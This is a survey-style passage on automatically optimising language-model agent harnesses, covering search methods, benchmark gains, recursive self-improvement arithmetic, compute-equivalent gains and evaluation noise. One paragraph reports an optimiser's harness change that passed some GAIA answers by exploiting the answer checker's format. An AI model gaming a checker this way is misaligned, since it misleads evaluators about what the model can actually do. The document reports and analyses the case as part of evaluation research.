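Early searches changed only the instructions. APE and OPRO have a model suggest wordings and choose among them by score, which automates what Kojima and colleagues did by hand with their 16 sentences. OPRO also uses a model to propose solutions to other problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. GEPA adds reflection, in which a model considers what went wrong before it rewrites the prompt. According to the GEPA paper's title, this method can outperform reinforcement learning.

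Later methods search over code. ADAS represents an agent as a function in a program, has a model write better versions, and tests them on benchmarks including GSM8K. Meta-Harness searches over the harness's source code and gives the optimiser free access to files from earlier attempts.

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer) runs a code-improving program on its own code, and showed that a model could improve its own search strategy this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has coding agents rewrite their own code. It keeps a collection of variants instead of only the best one, so an agent that scores poorly now can still be the ancestor of a better one.

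Ursekar and colleagues tested how much the wider search adds. The agents being optimised ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The optimiser was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was limited to eight evaluations. The table gives the average of three runs. GEPA and the "prompts and settings" optimiser could change the same parts of the agent, while the "all code" optimiser could change everything except the model.

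| Benchmark | Starting agent | GEPA | Prompts and settings | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 7% | 21% | 11% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 38% | 38% | 42% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61% | 66% | 69% | 73% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 60% | 58% | 60% | 64% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87% | 86% | 88% | 86% |
| Average | 50% | 54% | 54% | 61% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on tasks that need tools. On GPQA and MATH, Ursekar and colleagues varied the budget from 2 to 32 evaluations and the scores stayed flat, so a longer search would probably not have helped. The GAIA gain was measured from an agent with no tools, and there was no separate test set, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated. The gains were smaller when they started from better agents. On GAIA, the largest was 11.5 points for a simple agent with four tools and 6.9 points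 for a more elaborate one.

The optimisers mostly edited prompts, even though they could edit all the code. Across the main experiment's 105 runs, not counting GEPA's, they tried a prompt change more than half the time in every phase after the first. Their changes also became less varied after the first phase, perhaps because they went back to editing prompts when more ambitious changes failed.

The improved harnesses did not always help other models. The best one for TAU-Bench Retail, tuned with GPT-4.1 mini, raised GPT-4.1 by 24 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 22. But the best one for GAIA raised GPT-4.1 by 7 points and lowered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 6. Transfer between tasks was also unreliable. In one run, the optimiser added a tool that verified answers in several steps. This raised the GAIA score by 5.75 points but lowered the SimpleQA score by 17.8, because simple factual questions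 didn't need the extra steps.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*HarnessX* reports some of the largest gains. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the harnesses of three other models on five benchmarks, for up to 15 rounds each. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain was 14.5 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most on ALFWorld, rising from 53.0% to 97.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 83.6% to 94.8%. *HarnessX* suggests that a harness can make up for mistakes that weaker models can't correct on their own.

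That pattern is not consistent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen had the lowest starting score and the smallest gain. On GAIA, Qwen gained 17.1 points and Sonnet gained 9.7, but Qwen started much further from a perfect score. Qwen closed 21% of its own gap to a perfect score, and Sonnet closed 37%.

All of these scores come from the tasks used for the search, and each is from the best round, so they probably overstate the benefit on new tasks. The choice of round can matter a lot. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 never scored above its initial 73.8%, and by round 15 it had fallen to 49.5%. *HarnessX* tries to prevent such declines by rejecting any change that makes a previously solved task fail. But a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If the success rate per attempt drops from 90% to 60%, the task still passes 84% of the time, so small losses can go undetected and add up.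 When the system instead kept several harnesses and sent each question to the one that had done best on similar questions, GPT-5.4 reached 87.4%.

An optimiser can also find ways to score well without doing the task. One change to Sonnet's harness raised its GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Better retrieval accounted for most of the newly solved questions, but some answers passed because the new tool exploited regularities in the format the answer checker accepted.

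Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, kept the test tasks out of the search by using five of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games for development and the other 20 for testing. Each model wrote a harness from a minimal starting point and played the development games through it. It then received its code, traces, scores and costs, and could revise anything. After a second revision, they compared all three versions. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, giving 27 sequences of harnesses.

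| | Development games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first harness | 26.13 | 24.54 |
| Average change after two revisions | +8.42 | +2.80 |

The 95% interval for the average gain on unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average could be zero or a useful improvement. About two thirds of the gain on the development games did not carry over to the unseen ones. The average change was small, but some sequences changed a lot in each direction. On the unseen games, 15 sequences improved and 12 got worse. When Lehmann and Vahdati retested one large gain and one large loss, they again found a gain of about 31 points and a loss of about 17.

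Some of the changes were to memory, which was also important in the hand-built harnesses for these games. In one sequence, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness managed memory, observations and the number of actions, and its score on unseen games rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, it replaced a continuing chain of replies with independent calls and limited notes. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99.

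The models could leave a harness unchanged but never did, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. In practice, the experiment therefore lacked step 5, the decision to keep or discard a change. Lehmann and Vahdati later calculated the results of using whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. The average gain on unseen games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and the number of sequences that got worse would have fallen from 12 to 5. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

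Results from other groups, summarised by Lehmann and Vahdati, also suggest that the rule for accepting edits matters. In SEAGym, a system completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points. RRSI, which limits the size of each edit and accounts for noise and cost before accepting it, produced gains that carried over to new tasks during 20 to 40 rounds.

Higher scores were possible on the ARC games. A harness developed with human guidance scored 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built and revised for itself averaged 39.95 on the 20 unseen ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people could use all the public games when choosing their design.

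*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build a good harness for programming. Each agent had six hours, no internet access and only Python's standard library. The researchers then ran three models in each harness and had each model write three pieces of fast GPU code and fix two bugs. Of 11 agents, only Claude Opus 5.5 built a harness that scored higher than Claude Code, the human-built reference (0.468 to 0.438). Models in the Opus 5.5 harness did worse on the GPU code but fixed three bugs in six attempts, compared with two in Claude Code. One bug fix adds 0.067 to the score, more than the whole lead, so the result is better evidence that Opus 5.5 can build a harness roughly as good as Claude Code than that it can build a better one.

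### Whether the gains compound

A model that improves its own harness might seem to be in a loop that could run away, with each improvement making the next one easier. Whether it does depends on how the gain in one round compares with the gain in the round before. Suppose that the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the last. After n rounds the total is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for r ≠ 1.

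If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g/(1 − r). For example, if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 20 points, however long the search continues.

| Ratio r | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | none |
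| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | none |

With a constant ratio, the gains fail to settle only if r is at least 1, and they speed up only if it is more than 1. (The points here stand for some measure of ability without a ceiling, since a benchmark score can't pass 100%.)

The experiments don't measure r directly, but it seems to be well below 1 in most of them. On tool-use tasks, Ursekar and colleagues usually found the best version in the first half of a run. In *HarnessX*, all three models reached their best score on SWE-bench Verified in the second or third round.

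One reason is that the model usually improves one harness while working in another. Lehmann and Vahdati's models wrote their code in OpenCode, a general programming harness that stayed the same throughout. A better harness for puzzle games doesn't help the model write the next version. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to a self-improving loop because they produce programs that improve code.

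Fixed weights still limit the ratio. Once a harness gives the model suitable tools and information, most remaining failures are ones the model would make in any harness. *HarnessX* calls this a "scaffolding ceiling", and Qwen's score on GAIA levelled off at about 37%. A better harness also has to suit the model that uses it, so *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates a model's skill at writing harness updates from how much it gains from them.

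Overfitting can inflate the ratio. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, and the scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. With that much noise, a search that tried ten equally good harnesses and kept the highest score would show a false gain of about 6 points on average. The false gain grows as the search tries more versions, so a development score can keep rising after real progress has stopped.

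Small gains are hard to find because testing is expensive. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. If three successive rounds produce gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points, the third needs 16 times as many runs as the first for the same confidence. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment cost at least $18,129 and could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. They estimate that running every version ten times would have cost about $145,000.

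### When harness gains feed training

Training the model on its attempts in the better harness removes the limit set by fixed weights. GRPO needs at least one success among the attempts at a question, so it can learn from questions the model always failed before if the new harness lets the model solve them occasionally. The trained model may then be able to use a harness that was too demanding for it before, and the search for better harnesses can start again.

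*HarnessX* tried this with Qwen3.5-9B. Each round used the same traces to revise the harness and train the model, and GRPO compared attempts at a task across different versions of the harness. When training was added to the harness changes, the best score rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop. These scores also come from the tasks used in the search. The comparison did not include training with an unchanged harness, so ordinary training might account for some or all of the extra gain.

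A loop through training has two links. Suppose that each point gained from the harness leads to a further a points from training, and each point gained from training leads to b points from the next harness. The ratio for one trip around the loop is then

r = a × b.

On GAIA, harness changes added 17.1 points and training added 4.3, so a was about 0.25. On WebShop, they added 13.0 and 5.0, so a was about 0.38. To reach a ratio of 1, each point from training would have to produce between 2.6 and 4 points from new harnesses. This is a rough illustration, since longer training might greatly increase a. The experiment also provides little evidence about b, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the harness changes and never became better at it. Lehmann and Vahdati note that claims about sustained acceleration would need longer experiments in which the optimiser can change too.

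Better harnesses could also help indirectly by making agents more useful for AI research in general. Five of the six tasks in Singularity-Bench concern other parts of building AI systems, such as training a model or running it efficiently. Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built reference on all six. In one task, an agent trains a small model further before a fixed round of reinforcement learning. The model that Opus 5.5 prepared scored 31.9% after that round, versus 17.5% for one prepared with a published recipe.

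A harness that suits a model can make it a much better AI developer. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, scored 0.656 in Claude Code and 0.373 in OpenAI's Codex, on an index where the human references score 1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better in Codex, scoring 0.697 against 0.487 in Claude Code. But the tasks allowed at most 12 hours on a few processors, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real self-improvement would require larger-scale work.

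*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such a loop. It notes that most technologies, including AI, have long had feedback loops in which today's output becomes part of tomorrow's input. It reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The paper derives the condition for this from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. It distinguishes this condition from full automation of AI research, which some people treat as sufficient. Automated researchers could still find each new improvement harder than the last, and progress would then slow unless they also received more computing power.

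## How large the gains on a fixed model are

The gains described so far are hard to compare. Worked examples added 39 points to PaLM's score on school arithmetic, and SWE-agent added 15 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on fixing software bugs, but a point on one test may be much harder to gain than a point on the other. Some researchers therefore convert each gain into the extra training compute needed to match it.

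### Converting points into training compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a technique's improvement. Let P = f(C) be the scaling curve, where P is the score that a model trained with compute C gets without the technique. Suppose that the technique lifts a model trained with compute C₀ to a score of P′. A model without the technique would need compute f⁻¹(P′) to score as much, so

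compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(P′) / C₀.

Suppose a developer's models score 30% on a mathematics test when trained with 10²⁴ operations, 45% with 10²⁵ and 60% with 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, so f(C) = 30 + 15 log₁₀(C / 10²⁴). A new prompt raises the smallest model's score from 30% to 42%. To gain those 12 points from training, the developer would need about 6.3 times as much compute (10^(12/15)).

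The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how steeply scores rise with training compute. The same 12-point gain would equal only a 2.5-fold increase in training compute if a tenfold increase added 30 points, but about a 250-fold increase if it added 5. A very large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that a technique is powerful, or that more training compute does little to raise scores on that test.

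### Estimates from published results

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated these factors for techniques applied after a model's main training. They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. They took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques and ran no new experiments.

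Those papers rarely include a full scaling curve, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small model that did better with the technique than a larger one did without it. On GSM8K, for example, writing out the reasoning improved the 62-billion-weight PaLM's score more than scaling the model to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute differs by the same factor as their size, about 9. This method often gives only a lower bound on the gain, since the paper may not include a model large enough to match the small one without the technique.

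The table gives some of the estimates. The last two columns show the compute used for any further training, as a share of the original training compute, and the compute used for each answer, relative to the unaided model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Further training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
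| Chain of thought | about 9 on GSM8K; less on several other tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier that picks one of 100 solutions | over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
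| Further training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

Only the first three rows leave all the weights fixed. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, puts the typical gain for all five kinds at between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and one of the paper's authors worked there.)

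These estimates cover only the benchmarks relevant to each technique. A calculator improves a model at arithmetic, whereas training with far more compute improves it at nearly everything, so a gain of 20 from a calculator does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Researchers who introduce a technique also tend to test it where they expect it to work. The survey's most extreme estimate, over 3,900, is for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, measured on tests of following instructions. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

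Gains also depend on the model's size. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate with results from more recent models, they found smaller gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes training methods that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. An estimate from one model is therefore a poor guide to the next. The measure also doesn't apply to tasks that a bare model can't attempt, such as running a chemistry experiment, so it leaves out much of what people build harnesses for.

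Training a model to reason has produced gains of similar size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a set of AIME practice questions. OpenAI changed the weights, so this is not an elicitation gain. The estimate also includes the benefit of the longer reasoning that o1 writes for each answer.

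### Large gaps between harnesses

For current models, researchers mostly report gains in points, because few have the scaling curves needed to convert them. One of the largest recent gaps appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a harness that the benchmark's team wrote to compare models on equal terms. The same model scored 78% in Claude Code, according to the team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Corrections to the grading then raised that score to 95%.

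Other models gained less from the switch from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, and the older Opus 4.1 fell by almost 10 points. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later repaired the benchmark more thoroughly and tested three models, each in three harnesses, on its 39 tasks.

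| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The gap for Opus 4.5 between CORE-Agent and Claude Code is now under 8 points, or three tasks. Even that gap may not come from the harness, since Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent. But GPT-5.4, with the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, solved 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in OpenAI's Codex, a gap far too large to be chance.

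Nadgir and colleagues found a partial explanation for this in the logs. When a paper's code fails to run, an agent can repair the fault or write its own version of the analysis. Across all the runs, direct repairs led to a right answer 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents in Codex repaired the code directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 also often had a vision model read a number off a chart, which it almost never did in Codex. This worked well when the paper's own code had just drawn the chart, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code.

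### Small gaps between harnesses

Most recent comparisons of coding harnesses have found much smaller gains. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

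Even the 8 points are hard to interpret, because a model can score differently on a repeat of the same test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han) measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median case. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. After a change of harness, the model also edited nearly the same files as it did in a repeat.

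On the benchmark's other 447 tasks, with four of the models, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons between harnesses. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This is probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 34 OpenCode runs ended this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, and it led again when they reran both. On the other 447 tasks, the same model's scores in those two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

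*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on private programming tasks and on contest problems published after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. Each model attempted 80 tasks in its developer's own harness and in deepagents, a harness that works with any model. Compared with deepagents, the developer's harness was 1.25 points worse for Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points better for GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). The study found no clear average advantage for the developers' harnesses but doesn't rule out a useful one.

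An average near zero can also hide a gain on some tasks and a loss on others. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on the 61 repository tasks and 24 points better on the 19 contest problems, which nearly cancel out overall. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

What each study compared helps explain why some gaps are large and others small. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let a model read files, run commands and see the results, and developers have spent years improving such programs on bug fixes like those in SWE-bench. Replacing one good harness with another therefore adds little. The gap is large when one harness lacks something the task requires or steers the model towards a poor method, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. The comparison between SWE-agent and a single model call is another example.

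Liu and Han cite results from *Agents' Last Exam* in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Choosing a better model therefore usually matters more than choosing among good harnesses.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

A stronger model might need less help from its harness, but it might also be able to use help that a weaker model can't. A survey by Guo and colleagues collects public results on SWE-bench Verified that, at first glance, suggest the gains shrink as models get stronger. The last column gives the share of the worst harness's failures that the best one avoids.

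| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Spread | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points | 16% |

The spread in points falls sharply for the Opus models, but a model that already solves 73% of the tasks has much less room to improve. The decline is modest when measured by the share of failures avoided.

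The comparison has other weaknesses. In the last row, the 73.2% is for Opus 4 and the 77.6% is for Opus 4.5, and some of the scores come from runs with more reasoning than others. Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.5, in a harness it has not published, is 80.9%. The 33.6% entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 2024, but the model's other entries, where the survey gives a version, refer to an October update. If the weights changed in between, the 33.6% doesn't belong in the comparison, and the model's spread falls from 20.0 points to 4.6, about the same as for Opus.

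Gains show little sign of shrinking on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with public results in at least three harnesses, and the median spread between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6%, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in their own developers' harnesses. But these are leaderboard entries, and entrants often tune their harnesses for the leaderboard. Popular models also attract more entries, which tends to widen their spread.

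Starace tested the question under more controlled conditions by comparing three harnesses on GAIA. Before collecting data, he registered a prediction that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps between harnesses. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

| Model | Level 1 questions | Level 2 questions |
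|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Anthropic models, the elicitation gap is smaller for stronger models on the easier questions, as predicted, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap. Starace concludes that the gap isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve. But his evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Counting the spoiled runs as wrong answers halves Opus's level 2 gap and lowers Sonnet's to 10 points and Haiku's to 20, so Haiku, the weakest model, again has the largest. He also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, though most people turn it on for hard questions.

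A harness may help most on tasks that are hard for the model but still within its reach, which would fit most of these results. Opus needed little help with level 1 questions but a good deal with level 2. Haiku could not make use of the most structured harness, in which the model writes a full plan and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. It solved only 23% of the level 1 questions that way. If so, the gain on any one benchmark will eventually shrink as models master it, while harnesses begin to help on harder tasks.

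### What happens when techniques are combined

The effects of two techniques can be separate or can partly overlap. In the invented example, a prompt with a compute-equivalent gain of 6.3 added 12 points. Suppose a voting method has a gain of 4, which adds 9 points on the same curve. If the effects are separate, using both is like multiplying training compute by 6.3 × 4, or about 25, and adds 12 + 9 = 21 points. Multiplying the compute gains matches adding the points as long as the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the effects overlap, the total is smaller.

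Davidson and colleagues give one estimate for a combination of techniques. Further training on cleaned text had a gain of over 67 on mathematics, and adding a majority vote raised this to over 2,000. Because both numbers are lower bounds and there is no estimate for voting alone, they don't show whether the gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues say the total improvement available from combining techniques is unclear.

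The experiments with PaLM on GSM8K allow a more direct check, because they include two prompts with and without a vote among 40 answers.

| Prompt | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| Worked examples | 56.5% | 74.4% |

Using worked examples instead of the single sentence adds 13.5 points with a single answer but only 5.2 points with a vote, so the two techniques overlap. The gain is smaller partly because voting leaves fewer failures to fix, but the examples also remove a smaller share of those failures, 17% compared with 24% without voting. A vote already corrects many of the occasional errors that a better prompt would have prevented. Notes and replayed reasoning overlapped similarly in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

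Techniques can also depend on each other. A search tool is useless without a loop that returns the results to the model, and generating many samples helps little without a way to choose among them. In other cases techniques conflict, as when worked examples lowered o1's score on medical questions. Multiplying the gains from separate papers therefore does not predict the total gain.

The number of tasks that a model can solve under at least one available set-up limits the total gain. Nadgir and colleagues calculated that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both have scored 100% on CORE-Bench if someone had always picked the best of the three harnesses for each task. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in CORE-Agent and seven in OpenCode, but only one task in both. Random failures would overlap about as much, so the model could solve nearly all of these tasks.

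Nobody could have obtained this 100% in practice, because it requires knowing which attempt succeeded. It is closer to pass@3 than to pass@1, and three runs in a single harness might have come close to it. Liu and Han's results suggest that luck plays a large part. When only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, it was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one the second time in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

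Before the corrections, CORE-Bench marked some right answers as wrong, so no harness could have raised Opus 4.5's score much above 78%. Compute-equivalent gain breaks down near such a limit. For example, if faulty tasks hold every model below 80%, no amount of training compute corresponds to a score of 85%, and f⁻¹(85%) doesn't exist.

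## Apparent gains from formatting, noise and broken baselines

A score can rise when neither the model nor the harness has changed, as the corrections to CORE-Bench's grading showed. It can also rise because a new prompt yields answers that the scoring program can read more easily, because someone reports the luckiest of many runs, because the old set-up was faulty, or because the new one gives the model access to the test's answers. None of these makes the model better at the task, and researchers can check for each of them.

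### Formats and answer matching

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could change scores a lot. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between parts of the prompt. Across 53 classification tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. On one task, the gap for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points. Larger models were sensitive too, and a format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time.

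Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. On one task, a different model ranked first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another. Each wording had only 100 test questions, so chance explains some of the changes in rank, but the wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks.

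Many of those scores came from rigid scoring rules. For two of their three benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the expected text exactly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such rules matter, using seven models and 12 wordings per benchmark. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles. Its usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and ignores what the model writes. Scored this way, Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy that ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, where the original scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, the wording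 made little difference under either method.

A judge model that is too lenient could hide real differences, so Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers per benchmark. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's. The same check shows that wording still affects individual answers, since the tested model was right with some of the 12 wordings and wrong with others on 27% of the questions. These changes mostly cancel out in the average.

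*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the output, and that some models were much more sensitive to format than others. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings they have not seen before, but the study it cites is from 2024. When a small change in wording causes a large change in recent models' average accuracy, the scoring is therefore more likely to be the cause than it was in 2023.

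Anyone who has saved a model's outputs can test whether a gain comes from formatting by scoring them again more leniently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored a model in training both strictly and leniently. Short training mostly taught the model the expected answer format. After 2,000 more steps, its lenient score also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain.

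### Luck and the best of many runs

Two runs of the same set-up rarely get the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 set-ups (three models, each with two harnesses and two temperatures) ten times each on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

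Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because rounding in the model's arithmetic can differ from run to run. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a program for building websites, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

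Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications that grow over ten requests, repeated its evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the 0.001 gap between Sonnet and Opus doesn't show that either is better.

The next table shows how many runs of each version a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the usual 5% significance level.

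| Real gain | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

A large jump needs few repeat runs to confirm it. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, it scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so variation between runs can't explain the rise from the bare baseline's 2.67%. Single runs are less reliable on small benchmarks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that comparing single runs on 45 tasks would miss a difference of a dozen points about half the time.

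The problem gets worse when someone tries many versions and reports the best. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, and each gets one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls less than x standard deviations above the average, the chance that all 20 do is Φ(x)²⁰. For a normal distribution, this puts the highest of the 20 scores at 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or

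1.87 × 1.5 ≈ 2.8 points.

The winner looks 2.8 points better than average although it is no better than the others.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average lead of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

A fresh run of the winning prompt removes this bias, because its luck the first time has no effect on the second. Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the lead is usually genuine. If the true quality of the prompts varies with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the share of the lead that should survive a fresh run is

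τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If true differences between prompts and measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best-scoring of 20 prompts would score about 4 points above average, but its true advantage would be about 2 points. Choosing by score can therefore be worthwhile even when the winning score is inflated. In *Harness-Bench*, using one set of tasks to pick a separate harness for each model raised the share of new tasks that earned full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, compared with one harness for all models.

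### Faulty baselines

A new method can also look good because the old one never worked properly. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software bugs with the model GLM 5.1. They connected it to the benchmark through two adapters, programs that pass the task to the harness and return its answer.

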